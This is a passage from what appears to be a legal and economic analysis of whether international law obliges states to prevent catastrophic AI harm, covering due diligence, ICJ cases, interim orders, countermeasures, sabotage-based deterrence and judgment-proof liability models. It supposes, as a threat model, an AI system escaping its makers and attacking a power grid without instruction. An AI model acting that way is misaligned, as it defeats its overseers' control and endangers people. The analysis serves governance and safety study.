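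As Sulyok explains, the law of the sea tribunal held that the standard of care is stringent where there is a high risk of serious and irreversible harm, and that states must follow the best available science. It added that a duty of due diligence can demand as much effort as a duty to succeed, and that the duty of care includes an obligation to adopt and carry out the necessary measures. This supports the earlier date of breach, because a government can fail to adopt a measure long before the harm that the measure should have prevented.

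The International Court of Justice has likewise said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to take appropriate action against greenhouse gas emissions, for example by licensing fossil fuel exploration. A claimant has to connect the breach with damage to obtain reparation, but not to establish responsibility. By analogy, A could have breached its duty by granting its company a licence. Any country could object to the breach if A owed the duty to all states, as it does for the climate.

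Climate change is an imperfect test of the law on future harm because the harm has already begun. Sulyok notes that proposals to phase out fossil fuels can rest on the backward-looking side of the duty of prevention, since climate damage is already widespread. A ban on a technology that has not yet caused a disaster would have to rest on the forward-looking side alone, where Sulyok found no judgments.

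Sulyok also considers three readings of how much the duty might forbid. On the strictest, states could not deploy a technology while there was any chance of significant harm to other countries. Sulyok finds a precedent for this in the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain practices outright. A more moderate reading, which Sulyok compares with the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, lets states develop the technology if they observe safeguards. The weakest reading lets states go ahead and deal with side effects as they arise.

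Sulyok argues against the weakest reading by citing another passage of Bosnia v. Serbia, where the Court said a state cannot satisfy a duty to prevent something it actively took part in. That would matter if A funded the dangerous system or ran the project itself. The moderate reading seems closest to what courts have done so far, since they have demanded assessments and consultation without telling a state to abandon an industry. The strictest reading would be hard to apply to AI because nobody can rule out serious harm from any very capable system, so it would amount to a general ban that few governments have knowingly accepted.

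Sulyok argues that states could exempt themselves from the duty of prevention by treaty only with the consent of every country that might suffer the harm, because a treaty cannot impose burdens on states that have not agreed to it. State A and its main rival could therefore promise not to complain about each other's AI laboratories, but they could not release each other from what they owe everyone else. The Inter-American Court went further in its 2025 opinion, holding over dissents that a ban on conduct that could irreversibly upset the ecosystem on which life depends is peremptory, meaning that states cannot contract out of it at all.

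### Whether the duty covers AI

Nearly all of these rulings concern the environment, and the physical test in the Commission's 2001 articles fits a pulp mill much better than software. The question is whether customary international law imposes a wider duty than the articles do.

Coco and Dias argue that international obligations apply to whatever tools states and companies come to use, and that nobody seriously doubts that international law in general applies to AI. They identify two general duties. One is the *Corfu Channel* rule, which they read as covering acts a state should know of, even if private people commit them. The other is the rule against significant transboundary harm. They think careful states may have to require impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation.

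Sulyok gives another reason to read the duty of prevention broadly. The duty grew out of the older principle that nobody may use their property to injure others, which the International Court of Justice applied to naval mines in *Corfu Channel* decades before it ruled on any environmental case. On this view, the duty covers pollution but is not limited to it.

But Coco and Dias wrote their chapter in 2021, and the dangers they had in mind included biased data, disinformation and autonomous weapons. A system that escapes its makers raises a different problem, because the *Corfu Channel* rule covers acts, and someone has to commit them. The rule clearly applies if a person steals the system and uses it to attack a power grid. If the system attacks the grid without anyone's instructions, a lawyer would have to treat the company's carelessness as the relevant act or rely on the rule against transboundary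 harm, which depends only on what happened and whether the state took care.

States have already argued over a similar extension, from land and water to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but they called this a voluntary norm. Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. The United States and Britain said in 2021 that they did not see enough state practice to establish a binding rule. UNIDIR lists remaining disagreements over the legal status of due diligence, the conduct and knowledge it requires, and how much harm triggers it.

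A five-year round of UN talks did not settle the matter. Near the end, the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others complained that the draft text did not adequately reflect the discussions of due diligence and state responsibility, according to Digital Watch, a news service on internet policy.

The cyber norm would also apply much later than the environmental duty. According to UNIDIR, UN experts said in 2021 that a state has the knowledge the norm requires when it is aware, or another state has notified it in good faith, that someone is carrying out a wrongful act from its territory. They added that states have no duty to monitor all computer activity within their borders. Training an AI system is not in itself a wrongful act, so the norm would not require A to act until the system, or someone using it, was already attacking other countries. The environmental duty would require A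 to look for the risk before training began.

Much therefore depends on which comparison states accept. A government that wants to leave its companies alone will say that AI is software and cite the cyber talks. Its neighbours will say that a dangerous AI laboratory resembles a chemical works, because the danger arises at a known place under a known company's control, before any wrongdoer is involved. The neighbours seem to have the stronger argument, at least for the largest systems, because a government can find and inspect a large data centre more easily than it can detect a cyberattack passing through its country's networks.

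### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues avoid the dispute over pollution and software by arguing from the right to life, which requires a state to take positive steps to protect the lives of people under its authority. They use precaution to extend this duty to threats that science has not confirmed, but they do not claim that extinction is likely.

The advantage of this approach is that a state could be in breach before any harm occurs. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that the duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state may violate the right to life even if the threat never kills anyone. On that view, Article 14(3) would pose no problem, because the state would breach its duty by leaving people exposed to the danger.

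Human rights treaties mostly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction, which limits what they can do for foreigners abroad. This limit matters less for extinction, because an AI that could kill everyone also threatens A's own population. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States is a party to the Covenant, but China has signed it without ratifying it.

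The use of precaution is the most disputed part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues treat it as a general principle of international law that now extends to any threat to humanity's existence. The International Court of Justice used it more narrowly in 2025, as a guide to interpreting states' existing duties. Even if A accepted the principle, it could reply that slowing AI down also costs lives, for example by delaying new medicines. A government making that reply would still have to assess the danger, since it cannot compare two risks after studying only one. But the reply does make it hard to derive a particular safety rule from precaution alone.

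### The Commission's new project

The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of these points. According to the Commission's guide to the topic, a working group recommended in 2024 that it take up due diligence, and in December 2025 the General Assembly took note of its decision to do so. Ridings's introductory first report, dated 4 March 2026, reviews the material on due diligence since the late nineteenth century and discusses what form the final text might take. UNIDIR notes that the report acknowledges the uncertainty about the legal character of due diligence, and that the project could extend to computer networks.

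Members discussed the report in July. Oyarzábal warned them against treating environmental law as a template for other fields, since some of its rules may be too specific to generalise. A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already tried to find common elements across fields and stopped because it lacked a workable method. For AI, a text less closely modelled on environmental law might cover software but require very little of anyone, because environmental law has the most detailed rules on what to do before harm occurs.

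Oyarzábal also wants the standard to take account of each state's capacity. This suits AI well, because the few countries with large AI industries would have to do more than the many without them. Oyarzábal also observed that a strictly territorial duty fits cyberspace badly, and pointed to a 2025 resolution by the Institute of International Law, a body of leading scholars, that links due diligence to sovereignty without mentioning territory or borders. If the Commission followed that approach, state A might have to supervise a company based there that trained its system in a data centre abroad.

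Governments then began debating the Commission's work in the General Assembly's legal committee on 26 October 2026, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Oyarzábal wants Ridings's second report to move from surveying the law to stating what it requires. For now, a government could deny owing any duty of care over AI without contradicting any rule the project has produced.

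## Legal action before harm: courts, interim orders and countermeasures

Suppose state B has reason to think that a company in state A is training an AI system that nobody will be able to control. Its evidence might be a leaked safety report or a former engineer's account. B asks how A is supervising the work, and A replies that this is an internal matter. B could sue A at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), persuade the UN to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, or put pressure on A directly.

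### Getting A into court

The Court can hear a case only if both states have consented. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) describes three ways to consent. A state may accept jurisdiction in advance over any legal dispute with another state that has done the same, as 74 states have. It may join one of the hundreds of treaties that give the Court jurisdiction over disputes about their terms. Or it may agree to a single case after the dispute has begun, which State A has little reason to do.

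Neither the United States nor China is among the 74. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it for supporting rebels there. It has since left two treaty protocols under which other governments had taken it to court. China's government told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise the acceptance its Nationalist predecessor had filed in 1946, and it has never filed one itself. No AI treaty gives the court jurisdiction over them either, so B could sue the two countries with the most advanced AI companies only if they agreed. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is the only permanent member of the Security Council among the 74.

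B would struggle to bring a case against a country that sells A its chips, because the Court will not decide a case if it must first judge the conduct of a state that is not a party to it. Lawyers call this rule the *Monetary Gold* principle, after a 1954 case about looted gold. The Court could hardly find that the supplier had helped A break the law without finding that A had broken it.

Even a state that has accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice may never have to answer a claim, as the Marshall Islands discovered. This Pacific country, where the United States tested nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, filed applications against nine states on 24 April 2014, accusing them of failing to meet their obligations on nuclear disarmament, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. It wanted a declaration of breach and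 an order to comply within a year, according to ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017). Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The other six states did not consent, so the cases against them did not proceed.

The Court dismissed all three remaining cases on 5 October 2016 without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), Britain objected that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claim, and the majority agreed. The majority held that for a dispute to exist, the respondent must have known, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant positively opposed its position. Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing in their legal duties.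 The Court found this statement too general because the Marshall Islands had not specified what Britain had done wrong, and Britain had not attended the conference.

The president's casting vote decided the British case after the judges split eight to eight. Yusuf, in *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, saw evidence of an emerging dispute with Britain before the filing. Bhandari, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, accepted the result but thought the Court should also have ruled on Britain's other objections, and raised the *Monetary Gold* principle.

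B can easily avoid the same mistake by sending A a formal note that names the company, the duty and the missing safeguards, and by keeping the reply. But a warning also gives A time to withdraw from the court's jurisdiction. In 2017 Britain rewrote its acceptance of that jurisdiction to exclude claims about nuclear weapons unless the four other recognised nuclear powers also consent and take part, and it now requires six months' notice of any claim. A government that expected lawsuits over AI could exclude them in the same way before anyone filed one.

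### An opinion without a respondent

The UN General Assembly can put a legal question to the Court without any particular state's consent. B would need enough votes in the Assembly, where A has no veto. Many governments have shown interest in this route. Garay and colleagues count 117 UN members that made written submissions in at least one of three recent advisory proceedings, on climate change, the occupied Palestinian territory and the Chagos Archipelago.

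The resulting advisory opinion is not binding unless another agreement makes it so. The constitution of the International Labour Organization makes opinions the organisation requests binding, and an AI treaty could do the same. The procedure is also slow. The Assembly requested an opinion on climate change in March 2023 and received it in July 2025. The Court also could not order A to suspend anything in the meantime, because an advisory case has no respondent.

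The Assembly has used this route against a dangerous technology before. In 1994 it asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered in 1996 that their use would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether that held for a state defending its survival. The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands sued over that obligation in 2014, but the Court declined to decide the case.

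An opinion on AI could still help B. The Court could say whether the duty of prevention covers software, when a government breaches that duty, and whether a state owes it to all other states. Those answers would strengthen every other step B might take, and B could get them without waiting for the International Law Commission to finish its project on due diligence.

### What an interim order requires

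Suppose A has accepted the Court's jurisdiction after all. A final judgment could take years, so on the day B sues, it also asks for an interim order suspending the training run. The Court can rule on such requests quickly. It issued its January 2024 order on Gaza 28 days after South Africa's request (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *ICJ Rules Israel Must Take Immediate Measures to Protect Palestinians*), and its order in the LaGrand case took about a day.

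*The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) sets out five conditions that recent orders usually list. The Court must appear to have jurisdiction. The rights B seeks to protect must be plausible, and the measures it requests must be linked to those rights. There must be a risk of irreparable prejudice, meaning damage that reparation after a final judgment could not put right. The matter must also be urgent, meaning that the risk is real and imminent.

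Of the requirements for an interim order, B would most easily meet irreparable prejudice, because few claimants have feared harm so clearly beyond repair. B could also easily show a link between the order and the rights it claims, if the order concerns the training run itself.

Plausibility has become harder to show. Beamguard's *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* traces the test to 2009, when a claimant had only to assert a right that could exist under the treaty. Since 2016 the Court has also looked at the facts. B would therefore need some evidence that A's supervision was inadequate, and A and its company would hold most of that evidence. The burden grows at the final stage. Savaresi's *State Responsibility* explains that a claimant must then identify flaws in how a state carried out broadly worded, imprecise duties.

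A's lawyers would probably focus on urgency. In 2006 Argentina asked the Court to stop Uruguay from building the pulp mills on their shared river. The Court refused by 14 votes to 1, partly because the mills would not open until August 2007 at the earliest, so pollution was not imminent. A would likewise argue that its system is still in training, has harmed nobody and is months from release. B would answer that a pulp mill cannot pollute before it opens, but an AI system might escape during training. If the Court waited for clearer signs of danger, it might not see them until the system had escaped.

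The judges would have to choose between these accounts within weeks, while the experts disagreed. University of Birmingham's *You are OK for now, but we are watching you* treats this as normal, because the Court always faces unproven facts and unsettled law at the interim stage and its Statute requires it to act anyway. But the Court has some freedom in how it deals with the uncertainty. Verfassungsblog (2025) criticises it for a "pick-and-choose" approach to the five conditions, and Beamguard lists three recent refusals in which the Court discussed only one or two of them. A needs to win on only one condition to defeat the request.

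B is more likely to get part of what it asks for. Saengkrai and Yüksel examined every measure states requested up to the end of 2024 and compared the periods before and after the 2001 LaGrand judgment, in which the Court first held that its interim orders are binding. After LaGrand, the Court granted fewer requests in full and more in part. It also became markedly less willing to grant requests where there was no imminent threat to life and no fighting. An AI case fits neither group well, because the possible death toll is enormous but there is no fighting.

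A partial order might require A to preserve evidence and report on its safety tests. Ireland got a similar order in 2001, when it asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from starting up a nuclear fuel plant beside the Irish Sea. The tribunal let the plant start but ordered the two governments to exchange information and monitor the risks. A request can help even if the court refuses it. In 1991 Finland failed to get an interim order against a Danish bridge that would have blocked tall drilling rigs from leaving the Baltic, and Denmark then negotiated a settlement.

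### What France did

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the Court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France replied that its acceptance of jurisdiction excluded activities connected with national defence, and it stayed away from the hearings. On 22 June the Court voted eight to six to order France, while the case was pending, to avoid tests that would drop radioactive fallout on the two countries' territory.

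France tested in the atmosphere that summer and again the next. In January 1974 it withdrew its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

But in 1974 the French president and ministers announced that the year's atmospheric tests would be the last and that testing would move underground. In December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France. Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted, so there was no longer a dispute to decide, and the Court never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. *A Recent Nuclear Weapons Fiasco by the International Court of Justice* calls the 1974 decision astonishing and sees the Marshall Islands ruling as another example of the Court's reluctance to deal with nuclear weapons.

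France kept its promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. When it resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case and failed, because the 1974 judgment covered only atmospheric testing.

France gave up the practice within 18 months of the order, but the order was only one possible reason. France was also facing protests and diplomatic pressure, it had another way to test its weapons, and it stopped after completing the tests it wanted. Australia and New Zealand still benefited, because every cancelled test meant less fallout. Stopping at that point would help B much less if the danger lay in the training run that A was determined to finish.

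### How often states obey

States have a fairly good record of complying with the Court's final judgments. In *Patience and Perseverance*, Webb used official statements and news reports to classify 20 final judgments from the past decade. A state counted as complying if it accepted the judgment as final and reasonably performed its obligations in good faith. States complied fully with five judgments, complied partly with four, and did not comply with four. Another five imposed no obligation.

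The compliance record looks better over a longer period, but sometimes only because the winner was patient. The Court settled the land border between El Salvador and Honduras in 1992, and the two countries finished marking it out in 2006, a delay that a border dispute can tolerate. Webb also reports the lawyer Aloysius Llamzon's view that compliance improved after the Nicaragua case partly because the Court became more cautious about its own jurisdiction. If so, the Court earned some of its good record by turning away cases in which the losing state might have defied the ruling.

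States comply with interim orders less often than with judgments. Garay and colleagues quote a 2004 study by Constanze Schulte, who found the compliance record of interim orders "far from satisfactory" and in stark contrast to that of judgments. They also quote a 2023 estimate by the lawyer Matei Alexianu, which put compliance at around 50 per cent and falling as the Court took on more contentious cases. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) likewise puts it at about half of cases since 2001, but does not explain how it defined compliance. That is a serious gap, because a state may obey one part of an order and ignore another, so the figure of half is rough.

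This probably overstates B's chances of stopping an important AI project. The United States executed Walter LaGrand in 1999 although the International Court of Justice had ordered it to do everything it could to delay the execution. In 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and the Kremlin's spokesman rejected the order at once. In 2023 it ordered Azerbaijan to act over the blockade of Nagorno-Karabakh. *Provisional Measures at the ICJ in the Cases of Armenia and Azerbaijan* (Baghdassarian, 2023), written from an Armenian perspective, reported that nothing had changed 43 days later. A government that sees AI as a matter of national power will feel about it much as France felt about its nuclear bomb.

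The International Court of Justice cannot force a state to comply with its judgments. The UN Charter lets the Security Council enforce them, but the Council has never done so. In 1986, Nicaragua asked the Council to call on the United States to comply with a judgment, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, however, states have complied every time the Court has ordered them to report on what they were doing to carry out an interim order. Until recently the Court kept nearly all such reports confidential. Under a rule in force since 2 February 2026, it must publish them as soon as possible, in whole or in part, unless a party objects and the Court decides otherwise. In January it had already published twelve reports by Myanmar, totalling almost 1,600 pages.

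For AI, public reporting may matter more than the power to order a halt. B could ask the Court to make A report every month on what its company had tested and found, and engineers around the world could check the reports for mistakes. But Open Legal Blog Archive's *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) warns that governments may use the reports to promote their own version of events, or refuse to report at all now that outsiders will read them. A would certainly object to publishing anything it considered a trade or military secret.

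An order may have some effect even if A ignores it. Alexianu (2024), in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, points out that campaigners in the Netherlands were already suing to stop deliveries of aircraft parts to Israel and could cite the Court's order as proof that the Dutch government was on notice. Campaigners in a country that exports chips to A could try the same argument. Alexianu also expects orders to have more influence on a government that cares about its reputation and depends on allies. Only some of the countries that might host a dangerous AI project fit that description.

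B would have to use the order while it lasted. In February 2024 the Court decided that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's main complaints about the invasion. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that Russia's duty under the 2022 order to suspend its military operation probably lapsed then. Ukraine could still rely on the general ban on the use of force, but B might have no comparable rule on AI.

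### Countermeasures

If no court can hear the case, or A ignores the order, B can put pressure on A directly. B may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing export licences that no treaty obliges it to grant. It can also take countermeasures, which means deliberately breaking an obligation it owes to A. For example, B might suspend landing rights for A's airlines or freeze A's assets until A starts supervising the company properly. The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility set out the conditions for countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54.

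B can take countermeasures only if A has already broken the law, and a well-founded fear that A soon will is not enough. So B can act before the system escapes only if A's failure to supervise the company is already a breach, and the law on that point is unsettled. B also acts at its own risk, because if a tribunal later found that A had taken reasonable care, B would be the one that broke the law.

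B has to call on A to comply, notify it of the planned countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may skip the last two steps if it urgently needs to protect its rights. The measure should be reversible as far as possible, and it must end when A complies. It must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach is and which rights are at stake. In the Danube dams case, the Court found that Czechoslovakia responded disproportionately to Hungary's withdrawal from a joint project when it diverted most of the river. Before a disaster, B has suffered only exposure to a risk. A tribunal would allow B very little if it considered only actual losses, but it might allow a lot if it gave weight to the right to life of B's people.

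If the danger is worldwide and B does not count as an injured state, it is also open to dispute whether B may take countermeasures at all. Article 54 says only that states entitled to complain under Article 48 may take "lawful measures", but does not specify whether these include countermeasures. The Commission chose this wording in 2001 because it had found too little state practice to support a firm rule. Many governments that Russia had not attacked have since frozen Russian state assets over the invasion of Ukraine, but they have seldom called these freezes countermeasures.

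Garay and colleagues argue that when the Court recognises an obligation as owed to all states, even uninjured states may take countermeasures to enforce it. They also claim, more boldly, that each state owes it to all other states to comply with the Court's decisions. The UN Charter forbids states to settle their disputes by force, so all of them have an interest in a peaceful alternative that works.

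This would give B allies, but the bolder claim requires a decision against A, which the Court can make only if A has consented to its jurisdiction. An advisory opinion might be enough for the first argument, if the Court stated in it that the duty to prevent AI disasters is owed to all.

Garay and colleagues also answer the objection that such a rule would favour powerful states, which is a serious worry for AI. If A is one of the two leading AI powers, the country best able to hurt it economically is the other one, which has commercial and military reasons to find that A has broken the law. B, with a small economy, could suspend every treaty it has with A and barely affect it.

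### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some writers on AI strategy expect states to rely on sabotage rather than legal action. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that if a rival were building an AI that could dominate it or slip out of control, any great power would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by a physical attack on data centres. Because each side knows this, each has a reason not to try for a decisive lead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and agree on inspections.

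As a deterrent, legal action before harm has one clear advantage over reparation, because the penalty comes before the catastrophe. A government can't easily ignore the prospect of losing its most expensive computers next month.

There are considerable legal obstacles to using or threatening force to stop AI training. The UN Charter forbids both the threat and the use of force, and countermeasures may involve neither. A state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but training an AI model is not one. The Security Council took a similar view of preventive strikes in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel said would be used to make weapons.

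Sabotage that falls short of force, as some cyber operations might, could in principle qualify as a countermeasure. But the attacker would have to be responding to a breach by the other state, trying to bring that state back into compliance, and doing only damage that it could reverse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe sabotage in response to a rival's bid for dominance, and getting ahead in AI does not by itself break any law.

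A state might instead plead necessity, which requires no earlier breach. Necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Hungary pleaded it in the Danube case to justify abandoning the dams, and lost because the dangers it feared were too uncertain and too far off. A state that sabotaged an AI project would have the same difficulty showing imminence as B did with its interim order.

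An illegal threat can still deter, but critics doubt that this one would. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), question the comparison with nuclear weapons and warn of escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. With AI, a government would have to strike first, based on a guess about how far its rival's research had got, and the rival might treat the strike as the start of a war.

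The threat could also make B's legal case harder to bring. A government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its largest projects, spread them over several sites and tell foreigners nothing about them. But B can't prove that A's supervision is careless without learning what the company is building and how A checks it.

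## Deterrence theory and tests of it on firms that cannot pay

Economists who study accidents assume that anyone who may have to pay for harm will spend money to avoid causing it, but no more than they expect to save in liability. On that assumption, one can estimate how much state A's government would spend on precautions because of a future legal claim. Having to pay reparation after a catastrophe seems unlikely to prompt much spending, but penalties that A could incur beforehand look somewhat more promising.

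### What a threatened payment is worth

Let p be the chance that A's AI company causes a disaster, q the chance that A then has to pay, H the harm, and W the most that A could pay. The payment A should expect is:

p × q × (the smaller of H and W)

The last term comes from research on companies rather than countries. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models people and firms that might cause more harm than they can pay for. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it loses everything either way. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

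Suppose an injurer spends x on safety, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. Society does best when x + p(x)H, the safety spending plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. That means spending until the last dollar cuts the chance of an accident by 1/H. An injurer that can lose only W, and that cares only about its average outcome, minimises x + p(x)W instead, so it stops when the last dollar cuts the chance by 1/W.

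An injurer that owns $1 million and could cause $100 million in harm will reject any safety measure that cuts the risk by less than one in a million per dollar spent. Measures a hundredth as effective as that would still be worth their cost to society. If the injurer might also escape payment, it rejects even more measures, because the amount it expects to lose falls from its assets, W, to qW, where q is the chance that it has to pay. Shavell found that if the law makes injurers pay regardless of fault, those with few enough assets take no care.

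### An example with invented numbers

Suppose state A's AI project is worth $2 trillion to A and has a 1% chance of doing $1,000 trillion of harm worldwide, 4% of it in A. If the harm occurs, there is a 10% chance that A has to pay, and it can pay at most $1 trillion. These figures only illustrate how the quantities compare and are not estimates.

| Quantity | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
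| Benefit to A | assumed certain | $2 trillion |
| Harm to the world | 1% × $1,000 trillion | $10 trillion |
| A's own share of the harm | 4% × $10 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| A's legal payment | 1% × 10% × $1 trillion | $1 billion |

A expects a net gain of almost $1.6 trillion and builds the system, although the world as a whole should expect to lose $8 trillion. In its decision, A gives 400 times as much weight to the damage it would do to itself as to the prospect of a claim.

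If better courts made payment certain, A would still go ahead, because the ceiling on what it can pay means its expected bill would rise to only $10 billion. A would also go ahead if it could pay for all the harm it did to others but still had a 90% chance of escaping payment, since it would then expect to pay $0.96 trillion. The project would stop only if both changes were made, which would raise the expected bill to $9.6 trillion.

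Other states could instead punish A for failing to take reasonable care with a sanction that costs it $20 billion, such as the loss of trade privileges. If they impose it with 50% probability, whether or not any harm occurs, a careless A expects to lose $10 billion, ten times the expected legal payment. That is still far too little to make A give up a project that leaves it $1.6 trillion better off.

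But A can also keep the project and take more care. If proper licensing and testing cost $3 billion and would protect A from the sanction, a $10 billion threat is enough to make A pay for them. A sanction for carelessness only has to exceed the cost of care, which may be tiny compared with the harm or the value of the project.

A sanction for carelessness also works on a government that doesn't believe in the danger, because its officials may still worry about losing trade privileges next year. A's decision depends on its own estimate of p. If its officials put the chance of disaster at one in ten thousand, the expected legal payment falls from $1 billion to $10 million, while the expected sanction stays at $10 billion.

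### Fault and the scale of the project

Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe when the law makes injurers pay only if they were careless, as the duty of prevention does. Suppose, leaving aside A's own losses, that an $800 million inspection programme would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If A had to pay regardless of fault, the programme would reduce A's expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million, and A would not buy it. If A had to pay only when careless, and the programme counted as reasonable care, A's expected payment would fall to zero and A would buy it.

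The disadvantage is that a careful injurer pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so the law gives it no reason to consider whether the activity is worth the risk. With inspections, A's project would still cause the world an expected $5 trillion in harm, against a benefit of $2 trillion. Only a court that held the project itself to be careless could correct that, and courts have so far not done so.

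A should hardly need the law to adopt cheap safety measures. Halving the risk would save A $200 billion in its own expected losses, so a government that believed the 1% figure would pay for the inspections anyway. In this example, the law helps most when officials underestimate the danger, or when a measure costs more than $200 billion but less than the $5 trillion in expected losses it would prevent worldwide.

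### How governments differ from firms

*An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law* (Posner and Sykes, 2006) compares state responsibility to the rule that makes an employer pay for an accident caused by its truck driver. The driver often can't pay, and the employer can choose, train and supervise drivers. Similarly, a country's citizens bear the cost when their officials break international law, which gives the state a reason to control those officials.

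Posner and Sykes therefore think the case for state responsibility is strong only where a state can, at reasonable cost, supervise the people who might do harm. They use the Corfu Channel case as an example. Albania could easily have seen someone laying the mines, so liability gave it a reason to stop them or warn passing ships.

A government supervising an AI company can find a large data centre, but it may have nobody who can judge whether the system inside is safe. Posner and Sykes discuss a homeowner who hires a plumber. The law usually doesn't make the homeowner pay for the plumber's mistakes, partly because most homeowners can't tell good plumbing from bad. A government without AI experts is in a similar position. However, it can hire some, and a legal duty might push it to do so.

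It is less clear that governments respond to costs as firms do. A company's owners want profit, whereas voters care about many things, and a payment to foreigners may be a low priority. Posner and Sykes suggest that officials would still try to avoid such payments, because money sent abroad can't fund projects at home that win political support. But they call it an "optimistic conjecture" that government agencies would respond to liability much as firms do, and they knew of no empirical research to support it.

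They are more doubtful that liability changes the scale of what governments do. An army that may have to pay for war crimes will probably train its soldiers better, they argue, but its government will seldom call off the war. In the invented AI example, the threat of liability is likewise large enough to justify spending on inspectors but far too small to stop the project.

Liability is also a poor deterrent to a leader who answers to nobody, because the country pays and no one in it can restrain the leader. Posner and Sykes cite Hitler and add that a US president who cares about neither re-election nor the party's future may be almost as hard to deter. A democracy can partly guard against this by limiting its leaders' powers in advance, for instance by requiring the legislature's consent. A legislature worried about foreign claims might likewise require its consent for a military AI project.

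For a firm in A's position, economists would usually recommend regulation. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares liability with regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. AI companies generally know more about their systems than governments do, which favours liability. But inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit both favour regulation, and in A's case both problems are extreme. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that using the two together is generally best. A can regulate its company, but no regulator has similar authority over A. The nearest substitute is the duty of prevention, which depends on other states to enforce it.

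### If nobody survives

If humanity went extinct, A would make no legal payment, but it would also lose everything. Suppose its leaders value their country's survival at $300 trillion, another invented figure. A 1% chance of extinction is then an expected loss of $3 trillion, which is more than the project is worth, so a government that believed the risk was 1% would stop without any law. If A carries on, weak legal sanctions are a poor explanation. Its officials may think the risk is much lower, or they may be competing with a rival.

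If the problem is that officials do not believe in the danger, making states pay more for a catastrophe would achieve nothing. Better evidence might help, such as independent test results that officials find hard to dismiss. A duty to assess the danger before training begins could help produce that evidence, provided the assessment is more than a formality.

Competition can lead to disaster even when everyone accepts the risk. Suppose A and a rival each value survival at $150 trillion, and each has a $2 trillion project that separately carries a 1% chance of extinction. If only A builds, it gains $2 trillion and expects to lose $1.5 trillion, a net gain of $0.5 trillion. The rival has the same incentive. If both build, the risk nearly doubles, so each expects to lose about $3 trillion and ends up about $1 trillion worse off than if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because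 if A alone stopped, it would give up its $2 trillion and still face an expected loss of $1.5 trillion from its rival's project.

In this version, both states would stop if any state that builds faced an expected penalty of a little over $0.5 trillion, far more than the $10 billion in the earlier example. An agreement might work with a much smaller penalty if each side could quickly detect the other's cheating and restart its own project, since a state that cheated would then be giving up safety for a dangerous race. The agreement would depend mainly on inspection. The law of responsibility could help by settling what counts as a breach and how the other side may respond, but a claim for compensation would add almost nothing.

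### A test in the Texas oilfields

Some of the best evidence on judgment-proof firms comes from oil and gas wells. A company is supposed to plug a well that has stopped producing. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. If the company goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an "orphan" and the government often pays. Many Texas producers were small enough to be tempted to avoid the cost this way. Between 1996 and 2002, about 60% had annual revenue of roughly $250,000 or less, although the largest took in more than $2 billion.

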